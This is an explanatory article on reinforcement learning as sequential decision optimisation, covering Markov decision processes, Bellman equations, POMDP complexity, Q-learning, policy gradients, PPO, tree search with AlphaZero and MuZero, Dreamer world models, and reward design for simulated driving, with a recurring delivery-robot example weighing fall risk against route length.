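# Reinforcement learning as sequential decision optimisation, and the limits on its safe use in navigation and strategic planning

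## What is a sequential decision problem, and what counts as solving it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions, one after another, to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. Engineers use it to steer robots, drones and cars, and to plan in games and other contests where several parties act at once. Its mathematics comes from the theory of sequential decision problems, which took shape in the 1950s.

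A decision problem is sequential when each choice changes the situation for the next one. A shop that orders too much stock this week has less cash the next. A driver who moves into the exit lane early gives up the option of staying on the motorway. The choice with the largest immediate gain may lead to a bad situation later, so a good method has to weigh that gain against everything that follows. It can't do this by listing every possible future, because there are far too many.

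### The Markov decision process

The standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities and a table of rewards. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The reward R(s,a,s′) is the number assigned to this step, and it is negative when the step is penalised. In the simplest case, which is enough for most of the theory, there are finitely many states and actions.

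The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. *Markov Decision Problems*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, compares this with classical mechanics, where a body's position and momentum are enough to predict its motion without knowing its past. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. A robot's position alone is not enough, because where the robot will be in a second also depends on its current speed. Adding speed to the state fixes this, but the assumption fails again if the state omits something else that affects the outcome, such as a worn tyre, and the equations would not reveal the omission.

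A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability π(a|s) for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards collected over a run, with later rewards possibly discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a process never ends, because if no single reward is larger than M, the return cannot exceed M/(1 − γ). Discounting at 0.9 also gives the same expected return as not discounting when every step has a 10% chance of ending the run, with no further rewards or penalties.

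The value function V_π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The action-value function Q_π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Solving an MDP means finding an optimal policy, one whose value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Every finite MDP with γ below 1 has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, without using memory or randomness.

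### The Bellman equations

Finding the best policy directly, by computing the return of every policy and picking the highest, is impractical when there are many stages. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, the mathematician Richard Bellman (1954) observed that the number of possible sequences of decisions becomes unmanageable after a moderate number of stages, and that chance outcomes make enumerating them "virtually impossible". He attributed the difficulty to "a demand for too much information". To act, a decision-maker only needs to know what to do in the present state, provided that they will also know what to do in the next one, rather than the complete list of future decisions.

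This idea turns into an equation in two steps. The return from now on is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step on: G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1}. Now take the average of both sides, starting from state s and following π. The Markov property does the essential work here, because the expected return from s′ is V_π(s′) whatever path led there. The result is the Bellman expectation equation:

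V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV_π(s′)]

Each state has one such equation and one unknown, and the equations are linear, so ordinary algebra gives the value of any fixed policy.

For the best policy, write V(s), with no subscript, for the highest value that any policy can reach from s. Every policy must take some first action and then carry on from wherever it lands, and from s′ it can earn at most V(s′). No policy can therefore beat the best first action followed by the best continuation. A policy that takes that action and continues in that way reaches the bound. This gives the Bellman optimality equation:

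V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Once V is known, choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy. Bellman called the underlying idea the principle of optimality. Under an optimal policy, whatever the first state and first decision are, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the resulting state.

One of Bellman's examples resembles a safety problem. Someone owns two gold mines and one delicate machine. In either mine, the machine extracts a fixed fraction of the remaining gold with some probability, and otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks beyond repair. The best rule is to choose, at each stage, the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. Bellman warned against relying too heavily on this simple rule, because Karlin and Shapiro had already found a counterexample in a more complicated process.

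### Value iteration

The maximum in the optimality equation makes it nonlinear, so linear algebra no longer solves it directly. Value iteration solves it by repetition. It starts with any guess for V, such as zero for every state. It then puts the guess into the right-hand side, computes a new number for each state, and uses these numbers as the next guess.

Discounting guarantees that these repeated updates converge. Suppose the largest gap between two guesses in any state is D, and both guesses are updated. For any given action, the rewards are the same in both calculations and cancel, so the results differ by γ times an average of gaps, which is at most γD. Since no action's score differs by more than γD, neither does the best score. If one of the guesses is the true V, which the update leaves unchanged, then each sweep shrinks the other guess's largest error to at most γ times its previous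 size. After k sweeps, the error is at most γᵏ times what it was at the start. The same argument shows that the equation has only one solution, since an update would bring any two different solutions closer together, but it must leave both unchanged.

The speed of value iteration depends heavily on γ. To guarantee that the error falls to 1% of its initial size, it needs 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. At γ = 1 there is no such guarantee. For example, if a state gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself, its value grows by 1 on every sweep, without limit.

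Undiscounted problems can still make sense if every run is certain to end, or if the aim is to maximise the average reward per step. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, treated the second case, motivated by the problem of running a factory machine. The state records how many items the machine has produced since someone last examined each possible source of trouble, and the choices are to carry on, inspect or replace parts. Bellman proved that the best total over N steps grows like N times a constant that is the same for every starting state, provided that every state can lead to every other with at least some minimum probability. A looser condition would do, but the states must not split into separate groups with no movement between them.

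Ronald Howard (2002) recalled coming to the subject through business, in a study for the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company on mailing catalogues to customers. The model had about 50 states, and the reward was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues. Even with two choices per state, 50 states allow about a quadrillion policies. Value iteration on a vacuum-tube computer found the best one, which differed from the company's existing practice and did not maximise the immediate return. The predicted gain was a few percent, or several million dollars a year. Sears first tried the policy on a closely monitored sample of customers. When it extended the policy to all customers, the results closely matched the model's predictions.

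The experience led Howard to policy iteration, which works on the policy directly. It solves linear equations for the value of each state under the current policy, switches each state to the action that scores best against those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Unknown to Howard, Bellman had described a similar approximation "in policy space" in 1954, with the advantage that the return never falls from one round to the next.

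### A robot with two routes

A small example shows how the equations account for danger. A delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route takes one step, with a 10% chance of a fall, which ends the run. The long route takes three steps and has no risk of a fall. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step, +10 for arriving and −F for falling.

Without discounting, the short route is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1F, which is 8 − 0.1F, and the long route is worth −3 + 10 = 7. The two are equal when F = 10. The optimal policy takes the short route if F is less than 10, accepting a one-in-ten chance of a fall to save two steps, and the long route if F is greater.

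If γ is 0.9, the value of the short route does not change, because it takes only one step. The long route is now worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.81 × 10 = 5.39, so the short route is optimal for any penalty F below 26.1. At a penalty of 20, the long route is optimal without discounting and the short one is optimal with it, even though the floor and the chance of falling are the same. If discounting is read as a chance of stopping, a factor of 0.9 adds two 10% chances of stopping to the long route and none to the short one.

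Value iteration reaches the same answer in stages. Suppose F = 40, which makes the short route worth 4, and call the two intermediate points on the long route A and B. Starting from zero everywhere, the first sweep gives the start a value of 4, A a value of −1 and B a value of 9. The second sweep raises A to 7.1, but the start stays at 4 because its update still uses the old value of A, which makes the long route worth −1.9. On the third sweep, the long route is worth 5.39 and becomes the best choice. Each sweep carries the effect of the destination's reward back only one step, so stopping after two sweeps would have sent the robot down the dangerous short route.

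We can also calculate how high the risk of a fall can be before the short route stops being optimal. If the chance of a fall is p, the short route is worth 9 − (10 + F)p. If the long route is worth L, the short route is optimal whenever p is below (9 − L)/(10 + F). This threshold depends on the discount factor through L and on the penalty through F.

| Discount factor | Value of the long route | Penalty F at which the routes tie (10% risk) | Highest acceptable risk when F = 100 |
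|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 10.0 | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 6.83 | 11.7 | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 5.39 | 26.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 72.5 | 7.5% |

No finite fall penalty brings the acceptable risk down to zero. With F = 1,000 and no discounting, it is still optimal to accept a fall risk of just under 0.2% to save two steps. The acceptable risk also depends on the other rewards. Doubling the step penalty, for example, moves the undiscounted tie from F = 10 to F = 30. A policy is therefore optimal only for the chosen rewards and discount factor, and whether any such choice can express what the designer wants is a separate question. A designer who lowers γ only to make value iteration converge faster also makes the robot accept a higher risk of falling, perhaps without noticing.

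### When the state is hidden

In an MDP, the robot knows exactly which state it is in, but real sensors are noisy and cover only part of the scene. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore adds a set of observations to the MDP, and a probability O(o|s′,a) of seeing observation o when action a has led to state s′. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces the model to Åström in 1965, followed by Smallwood and Sondik's work on finite horizons and Sondik's on infinite ones.

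The latest observation is usually a poor guide by itself, because earlier ones also carry information. The remedy is a belief state, a probability b(s) for each possible state given everything seen and done so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o|s′,a) Σ_s P(s′|s,a) b(s) / Pr(o|b,a)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so it has the Markov property that a single observation lacks. This makes a POMDP an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman optimality equation holds for it in the same form.

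To see what this adds, suppose the floor of the robot's short route is equally likely to be dry, with a 2% chance of a fall, or wet, with an 18% chance. The overall risk is still 10%. With F = 15 and no discounting, the short route is worth 6.5, so the robot should take the long route, which is worth 7. Now suppose the robot has a moisture sensor that is right 80% of the time. A "dry" reading lowers the estimated risk to 5.2% and makes the short route worth 7.7, so the robot should take it. A "wet" reading raises the estimated risk to 14.8%, so the long route is still better. The two readings are equally likely, so using the sensor first raises the expected reward to 7.35, a gain of 0.35. The optimal policy therefore takes a reading whenever doing so reduces the reward by less than 0.35, without needing a separate bonus for caution or curiosity.

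Planning over beliefs makes the problem much larger. If there are two hidden states, a robot can assign any probability from 0 to 1 to the first, so it has a continuous range of possible beliefs. Planning ahead means choosing an action for every possible string of observations. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 such plans for two steps, 128 for three and more than two billion for five.

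### How hard is exact planning?

Fully observed MDPs can be solved in polynomial time when they are finite-horizon, discounted or average-cost problems. This means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual mark of a tractable problem. These methods were already known when *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that all three versions are P-complete. They are therefore among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and spreading the work over many processors is unlikely to speed it up dramatically. If each action has only one possible outcome, however, the problems can be solved very quickly in parallel.

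One of these methods is linear programming, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. The optimality equation can be solved this way by finding the numbers V(s) with the smallest sum such that, in every state, V(s) is at least as large as the score of each action. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that, until recently, the guaranteed number of arithmetic operations for general linear programming algorithms grew with the number of digits in the data as well as with the number of variables and constraints. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, which removes the dependence on the number of digits. Kalai (2026) describes it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, alongside a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum stochastic games with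 perfect information. Because exact planning in a discounted MDP is a linear program, it can now be done in strongly polynomial time for every discount factor.

Howard's policy iteration is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed in advance, as Ye showed in 2011. But *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs discounted problems on which the algorithm takes exponentially many rounds, even though no action has a random outcome. Dantzig's rule, which changes the action in one state at a time, stays polynomial on deterministic discounted problems whatever the discount factor, so Howard's method can apparently be slower even though it switches every state at once.

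Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partially observed. This makes it at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. With no observations at all, the problem is NP-complete. They also showed that, under standard assumptions, a robot can't avoid the difficulty by doing the heavy computation in advance. Even with unlimited preparation, carrying out an optimal policy would most likely need more time or memory during the run than an efficient controller can have. Hardness results of this kind are conditional, since NP-completeness, for example, rules out a fast algorithm only if P differs from NP. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, lists that question among those that AI has not solved.

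With no limit on the number of steps (an infinite horizon), no algorithm, however slow, can decide in every case whether a POMDP has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this, both with and without discounting, in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, answering a question that the 1987 paper had left open. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks explain in their survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that although the number of states is finite, there are infinitely many probability distributions over them, and a planner may have to search infinitely many plans before learning whether a solution exists.

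How much this rules out depends on what counts as a solution. The survey's further claim that even near-optimal solutions to discounted POMDPs are undecidable is too strong. Madani and colleagues claim their result about approximation only for undiscounted objectives. With discounting, the distant future hardly counts, so a planner can cut the problem off after N steps and solve the finite remainder. If rewards never exceed 10 in size and γ is 0.9, everything after step 88 adds or subtracts less than 0.01. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that this works even for a wider class of models, in which the transition probabilities are themselves uncertain. The threshold question is still only half solvable. If the value is above the threshold, longer cut-offs will eventually prove it, but if the two are equal the computation never stops. An engineer can tolerate this limit,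 but the amount of computation needed to solve an 88-step POMDP is a more serious problem.

Undiscounted goals are harder. A natural one for navigation is to reach the destination with the highest possible probability. This probability can be computed in polynomial time in an MDP, but for POMDPs in general no algorithm can even approximate it to within a non-trivial constant, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. They show that it can be approximated to any precision in a class of POMDPs where the state, once known, stays known. Even in restricted classes, approximation can take exponential time. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximating the long-run average reward is EXPTIME-complete for "revealing" POMDPs, where the true state is occasionally revealed,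 so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

The problem remains hard even for a simpler policy, in which a robot ignores its history and reacts only to the present observation. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that deciding whether a good enough policy of this kind exists is NP-complete over an infinite horizon, and that the best one can be approximated efficiently only if P = NP.

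Even the favourable results for MDPs express the amount of computation in terms of the number of states, which grows quickly. A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with eight headings and ten speeds, has 800,000 states. Adding ten doors that may be open or shut raises the total to more than 800 million. All of these methods also assume that the table of transition probabilities is known. Sears could compute its table from customer records, but nobody has one for a robot on an unfamiliar floor, so the robot has to learn from what happens when it acts.

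## How does reinforcement learning find a policy, and when does it plan ahead?

A robot without a table of transition probabilities can still try an action and observe the reward and the next state. Reinforcement learning uses many such samples in place of the averages in the Bellman equations. Some algorithms estimate the value of each action, while others adjust the policy directly. Both can use a world model, which predicts the next state and reward and may be given or learned, to simulate actions without taking them.

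### Learning values from samples

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action. After each step it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one, r + γ max Q(s′,a′). The new estimate is partly a guess, because it uses the table's current values for the next state. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. If the run has ended, there is no next state, so the new estimate is just r.

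The delivery robot's short route carries a 10% risk of a fall. If the fall penalty F is 50, a success brings −1 + 10 = 9 and a fall brings −1 − 50 = −51. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0, a first success raises the estimate to 0.9. If the robot then falls, the estimate becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × (−51 − 0.9) = −4.29. Both estimates are far from the true value of 3, and the robot learns about the danger only by falling.

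With a fixed learning rate, the estimate never settles. Even if it starts at exactly 3, eleven successes in a row push it above 7, the undiscounted value of the long route, and the robot then prefers the short route. There is a 31% chance that the next eleven trips all succeed. The usual remedy is to shrink the learning rate α as the robot gains experience. Murphy (2024) states in *Reinforcement Learning* that the table converges to the optimal action values if the learning rates decay properly and the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often. This guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot falls while learning, and it requires the robot to try dangerous actions too.

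Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means it can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. Its update assumes the best next action, whatever the robot does next, so it can also learn from old runs and from other controllers' logs. SARSA, a similar method, updates with the action the robot takes next, so it learns the value of the policy in use, including its exploratory moves.

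Taking the maximum in the update also tends to overestimate the value of a state. Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. After one try of each, the highest of the ten observed rewards is about 1.4 on average, so a slightly bad state looks good. Murphy calls this maximisation bias. Double Q-learning reduces it by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it.

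### What is lost with neural networks

A table with hundreds of millions of states is impractical, and it gives no information about states the robot has never visited. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, trained to reduce the squared difference between the old and new estimates. The best-known early example, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned to play Atari video games from screen images. Each update to a network's weights changes its estimates for many states at once, including those it uses as targets, whereas a table update changes only one entry.

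*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a two-state process in which value estimates can move steadily away from the true values. The first state always leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, every reward is 0 and γ is 0.99, so both true values are 0. The approximator has a single weight w and assigns the value w to the first state and 2w to the second, so w = 0 gives the correct values. An update at the first state moves w towards 0.99 × 2w, which is nearly twice as large. This also raises the second state's value, which moves the target further away. With a learning rate of 0.1, each such update multiplies w by 1.098, so 50 of them take it from 1 to about 107.

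Each update at the second state multiplies w by 0.996, so the error shrinks slowly. A learner that runs the process visits the first state once and then stays in the second, so w falls towards zero. If more than about 4% of the updates come from the first state, as can happen with data from another source, w grows without limit.

Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". It doesn't always cause divergence, but it removes the guarantee of convergence that tables provide. Murphy notes that a method that evaluates a fixed policy by bootstrapping does converge with on-policy data and a linear approximator. However, *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example in which training diverges even with on-policy data.

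DQN has all three parts of the triad. It trains on random samples of stored past transitions (experience replay) and computes its targets with an older, temporarily frozen copy of the network (a target network). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these techniques made training stable enough in practice but did not remove the underlying instability. There are now proofs for some cases. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable form of Q-learning with linear approximation, a target network and truncated values. Murphy reports a 2024 proof that covers neural networks if the last layer's weights are bounded, the layer before it is wide enough and its inputs are normalised. Even when training converges, any error that the approximator can't remove remains, and the estimates may still be wrong in states that the data do not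 cover.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods start from a policy π_θ(a|s) with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a network. Its expected return is J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ)G(τ), where τ is a possible run, p_θ(τ) its probability and G(τ) its return. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which changing θ raises J fastest. Only p_θ depends on θ, and ∇p = p∇log p, so

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) G(τ)

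This is an average over runs, which the robot can estimate by running the policy. The probability of a run is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, and the logarithm turns it into a sum. The transition terms don't contain θ, so their gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) = E[Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) G(τ)]

The robot can therefore improve its policy without knowing the transition probabilities, by making the actions of high-return runs more likely. An action can't affect earlier rewards, so counting only the rewards that follow it gives the same average update with less noise.

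The amount of remaining noise depends on the rewards. Suppose the robot has one parameter, θ, which raises the probability of the short route, and it currently takes each route half the time. With F = 50 and no discounting, a successful short trip contributes +4.5 to the gradient estimate, a fall −25.5 and a long trip −3.5. The average is −1, which correctly makes the short route less likely. But only one run in 20 ends in a fall, and without falls the average would be positive. A batch of 20 runs has a 36% chance of containing no falls, in which case the update, on average, wrongly makes the short route more likely.

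Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the return reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average, because action probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. The usual baseline is the value of the state. The difference then estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. For the robot, the baseline is 5 and cuts the variance by only 13%, because most of the variance comes from the rare falls.

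Actor-critic methods learn the baseline as well. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimate V of its value function. After each step the critic computes

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If δ_t is positive, the step went better than expected, so the actor makes the action more likely and the critic raises V(s_t). The actor can therefore update before the run ends. One-step estimates vary less than full returns, but errors in the critic carry over into them. Generalised advantage estimation blends the two with the recursion A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}. Setting λ = 0 relies on the critic after one step, while λ = 1 uses all the observed rewards.

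### PPO's clipped objective

The policy gradient is only valid for the policy that collected the data. Taking several large steps on the same batch can ruin a policy, but discarding the batch after one step is wasteful. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a compromise, PPO, which engineers now use to train many driving policies. Let ρ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

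min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" limits ρ to the range shown and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy took an action half the time. If the action turned out well, the objective rewards raising its probability to 0.6 but no further. If it turned out badly, the reward for lowering its probability stops at 0.4. The minimum matters when an earlier step went the wrong way. If a bad action's probability has risen to 0.7, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the full penalty still applies.

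Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty on large changes, the average was −0.39, because the score on one task was far below a random policy's. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, had the highest reward at the end of training in 28.

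*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to a trust region, an explicit bound on how far each update may change the policy. The clip is not a hard limit, because updates for one state can still change the probabilities in another. Even a perfect bound would limit only the change per update, so many small updates could still make a policy dangerous.

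### Searching with a known model

Q-learning and PPO train a policy in advance, and the finished policy reacts to each state without planning ahead. Planning at decision time uses a world model to compare possible futures before each action. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, runs a fixed number of simulations, focused on the most promising futures.

The search builds a tree whose root is the current state. A simulation starts there and moves down the tree, at each state choosing the action with the highest value of

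Q(s,a) + c√(ln N(s)/N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the search chose that action there, and c sets how much weight the search gives to uncertainty. When a simulation reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, the search adds the state and estimates its value, either by continuing the simulation or by using a learned value function. It then passes the result back up the path, updating the counts and averages. After the last simulation, the system typically takes the root action with the most visits.

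Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times, trying action A 80 times with an average result of 0.6 and action B 20 times with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.98, so the next simulation tries B. B's bonus shrinks as the search tries it more often, and if its average stays lower than A's, the search returns to A.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that guides this search with a neural network. For each position, the network outputs a probability P(s,a) for every move and a prediction v of the result. The search uses v to evaluate new positions. Its selection rule becomes, in simplified form, Q(s,a) + cP(s,a)√N(s)/(1 + N(s,a)), so it seldom tries moves to which the network gives a low probability. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second,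 compared with 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish.

The network's training data come from self-play, in which the program plays both sides. After each game, training moves v towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards the search's visit frequencies. This is a form of Howard's policy iteration. The search finds a better policy than the network's own, the network learns to imitate it, and the next search starts from the improved network. The method depends on an exact model, which the rules of chess provide by specifying which moves are legal, what position each one produces and when the game is over.

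### Learning the model

MuZero plans with a learned model instead of the game's rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). The model has three learned functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state, the second predicts the reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and an action, and the third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. MuZero then runs tree search on the hidden states. It is given the legal moves only for the current position, not for positions reached during the search.

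Training unrolls the model for five steps along a recorded run and compares its predicted rewards, values and policies with the observed rewards and the results of search. A hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen or board. This lets the model ignore irrelevant detail, but an engineer can't check whether an imagined state makes sense just by looking at it.

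How much search helped depended on the game. In Go, MuZero's learned model did as well as a perfect model even with 10 seconds of search per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, scores improved only slightly with more search, levelled off at around 100 simulations and then dipped a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model was less accurate. MuZero still played Atari well with a single simulation, which means following the learned policy without search.

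The Dreamer family of algorithms instead uses the model for training. According to *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dreamer compresses each observation into a short code, predicts the next code from the action, and predicts rewards and whether the run continues. An actor and a critic then train on imagined runs.

The latest version, Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three phases. It first learned to predict video from actions, then to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy by reinforcement learning on play simulated by the video model, which was no longer being updated. In the real game, it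 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes, compared with 11% for the best imitation-based agent that started from a general vision-language model. It found a diamond in 0.7% of episodes, which no earlier agent had done after learning from recordings alone.

Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 24,000 actions. With Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997, a reward that far away counts for practically nothing, so a fixed sequence of prompts leads the agent through intermediate tasks such as making tools. A person playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, against 5 for the best earlier model, but its memory covers only 9.6 seconds and items in the inventory sometimes change. To keep the model's predictions from becoming too optimistic, Hafner and colleagues trained them on ordinary play, without the extra examples of success used to train the policy, and penalised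 the policy for straying far from human behaviour.

### How search exploits a model's errors

Optimism is a problem because a planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan can look best because the model overestimates it. This is maximisation bias again, on a larger scale. Suppose the delivery robot has a safe route worth 7 and many untried routes, each truly worth 3. Its model's predictions for the untried routes have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the robot compares 20 untried routes, the highest prediction averages about 6.7, so it will usually keep to the safe route. If it compares 100, the highest prediction averages about 8, so it will usually take a route worth 3, and the extra search makes its decision worse.

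The errors tend to be largest where the model had little training data. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares the effect to adversarial examples, inputs designed to make an image classifier fail, except that here the planner's own optimisation finds the inputs. Long plans make the problem worse because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that training a policy on imagined runs has the same weakness, so removing search at decision time doesn't avoid it.

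The standard remedies keep the planner close to the data the model was trained on. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for driving, lists several: training several models and checking whether they agree, keeping simulated runs short and starting them from real data, and subtracting a penalty from the reward where the model's predictions are uncertain. As a result, the planner misses any better plan that lies outside the data. Collecting data there would widen the model's coverage, but in driving that means letting the car fail.

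*CriticJEPA* offers a less demanding alternative, in which another component proposes plans and the model only ranks them. The model's rankings separated good proposals from bad ones even when its rankings of plans found by direct optimisation were uninformative. *Back on Track* (2026) similarly confines a robot's search to actions near those of an existing policy. This reduces the exploitation of model errors, but doesn't eliminate it.

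### Trained policy or search?

A trained policy needs one pass through a network per decision, while search needs many. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in Go in about a tenth of a second. Dreamer 4's much larger model generates 21 frames a second on one high-end chip, so 800 one-frame simulations in sequence would take about 38 seconds, and the game runs at 20 frames a second. Parallel computation would shorten this, but with a model this slow it makes sense to train the policy inside the model beforehand instead of searching during play.

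Search adapts more easily than a trained policy when the goal changes. If the delivery robot's owner lowers the fall penalty from 50 to 5, the undiscounted value of the short route rises to 7.5, making it the better choice. A planner can use the new penalty at its next decision, whereas a policy trained on the old one keeps taking the long route until someone retrains it. As Murphy points out, a world model can be trained on data without rewards and used later for any goal. But if the floor becomes more slippery, a planner with an outdated model is as wrong as an outdated policy.

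Robots usually have continuous actions, such as steering angles, and their planners often search over whole action sequences. The cross-entropy method, for example, samples sequences at random, keeps the best, samples new ones around them and repeats. The robot carries out the first action or two and then plans again. Planning a fixed sequence ignores the robot's ability to choose later actions based on what it observes. In Murphy's example, one first action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and each state requires a different second action to earn 30. The best fixed sequence that starts with this action earns 15 on average, so the planner chooses another sequence that always earns 20. A planner that accounted for the robot observing its state before the second action would earn 30 every time.

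Recent work suggests that better search can matter as much as a better model. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a planner's learned model with the true dynamics while keeping the same cross-entropy search and amount of computation. Performance barely improved, and on one task it got worse. The remaining failures came from the search, which didn't find good plans even when the predictions were exact. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) instead used tree-building methods from classical robotics. In simulation, it matched or beat the success rates of the cross-entropy method and a related planner, and it reduced median planning time by a factor of up to 13.8.

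Many systems combine the two approaches. In AlphaZero, for example, the network narrows the search. *Back on Track* adds planning to a trained robot policy to correct it during use. The planner has to keep up with a moving robot, so its model predicts a compact description of the state instead of images. The model trains on its own predictions up to 16 steps ahead so that it learns to cope with its errors. The training data also include recordings of varied, undirected actions, because a model trained only on the policy's usual behaviour can't reliably predict the result of a correction.

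## How is reinforcement learning used to steer vehicles, drones and other machines?

To cross a city, a car must choose a route and then drive it in traffic. Choosing the route rarely requires reinforcement learning. On a road map, the same turn always leads to the same street, so a classical search method such as Dijkstra's algorithm can find the shortest route exactly. The algorithm works outwards from the start and always extends the shortest route it has found so far. Driving the route is harder because the next state depends on other road users, who react to the car and whose intentions it can't observe. Engineers therefore train policies for this part in simulators.

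### Turning a drive into an MDP

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator for training driving policies. The policy observes its own vehicle's speed, steering angle and position in the lane, the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the size, position and velocity of up to 20 nearby road users. It doesn't observe where the others are going or how they tend to drive, so the problem is partially observable. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy chooses one of 12 actions, each combining one of four settings of forward jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with one of three settings of sideways jerk.

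The policy earns a reward of 1 for reaching a waypoint and a small reward for making progress along its lane. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing, and braking or accelerating uncomfortably hard. The penalty for a collision is α + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a weight between 0 and 3. At 36 km/h, a collision therefore cancels out the reward for four waypoints for a driver with the highest weight, but for only one waypoint for a driver with a weight of zero.

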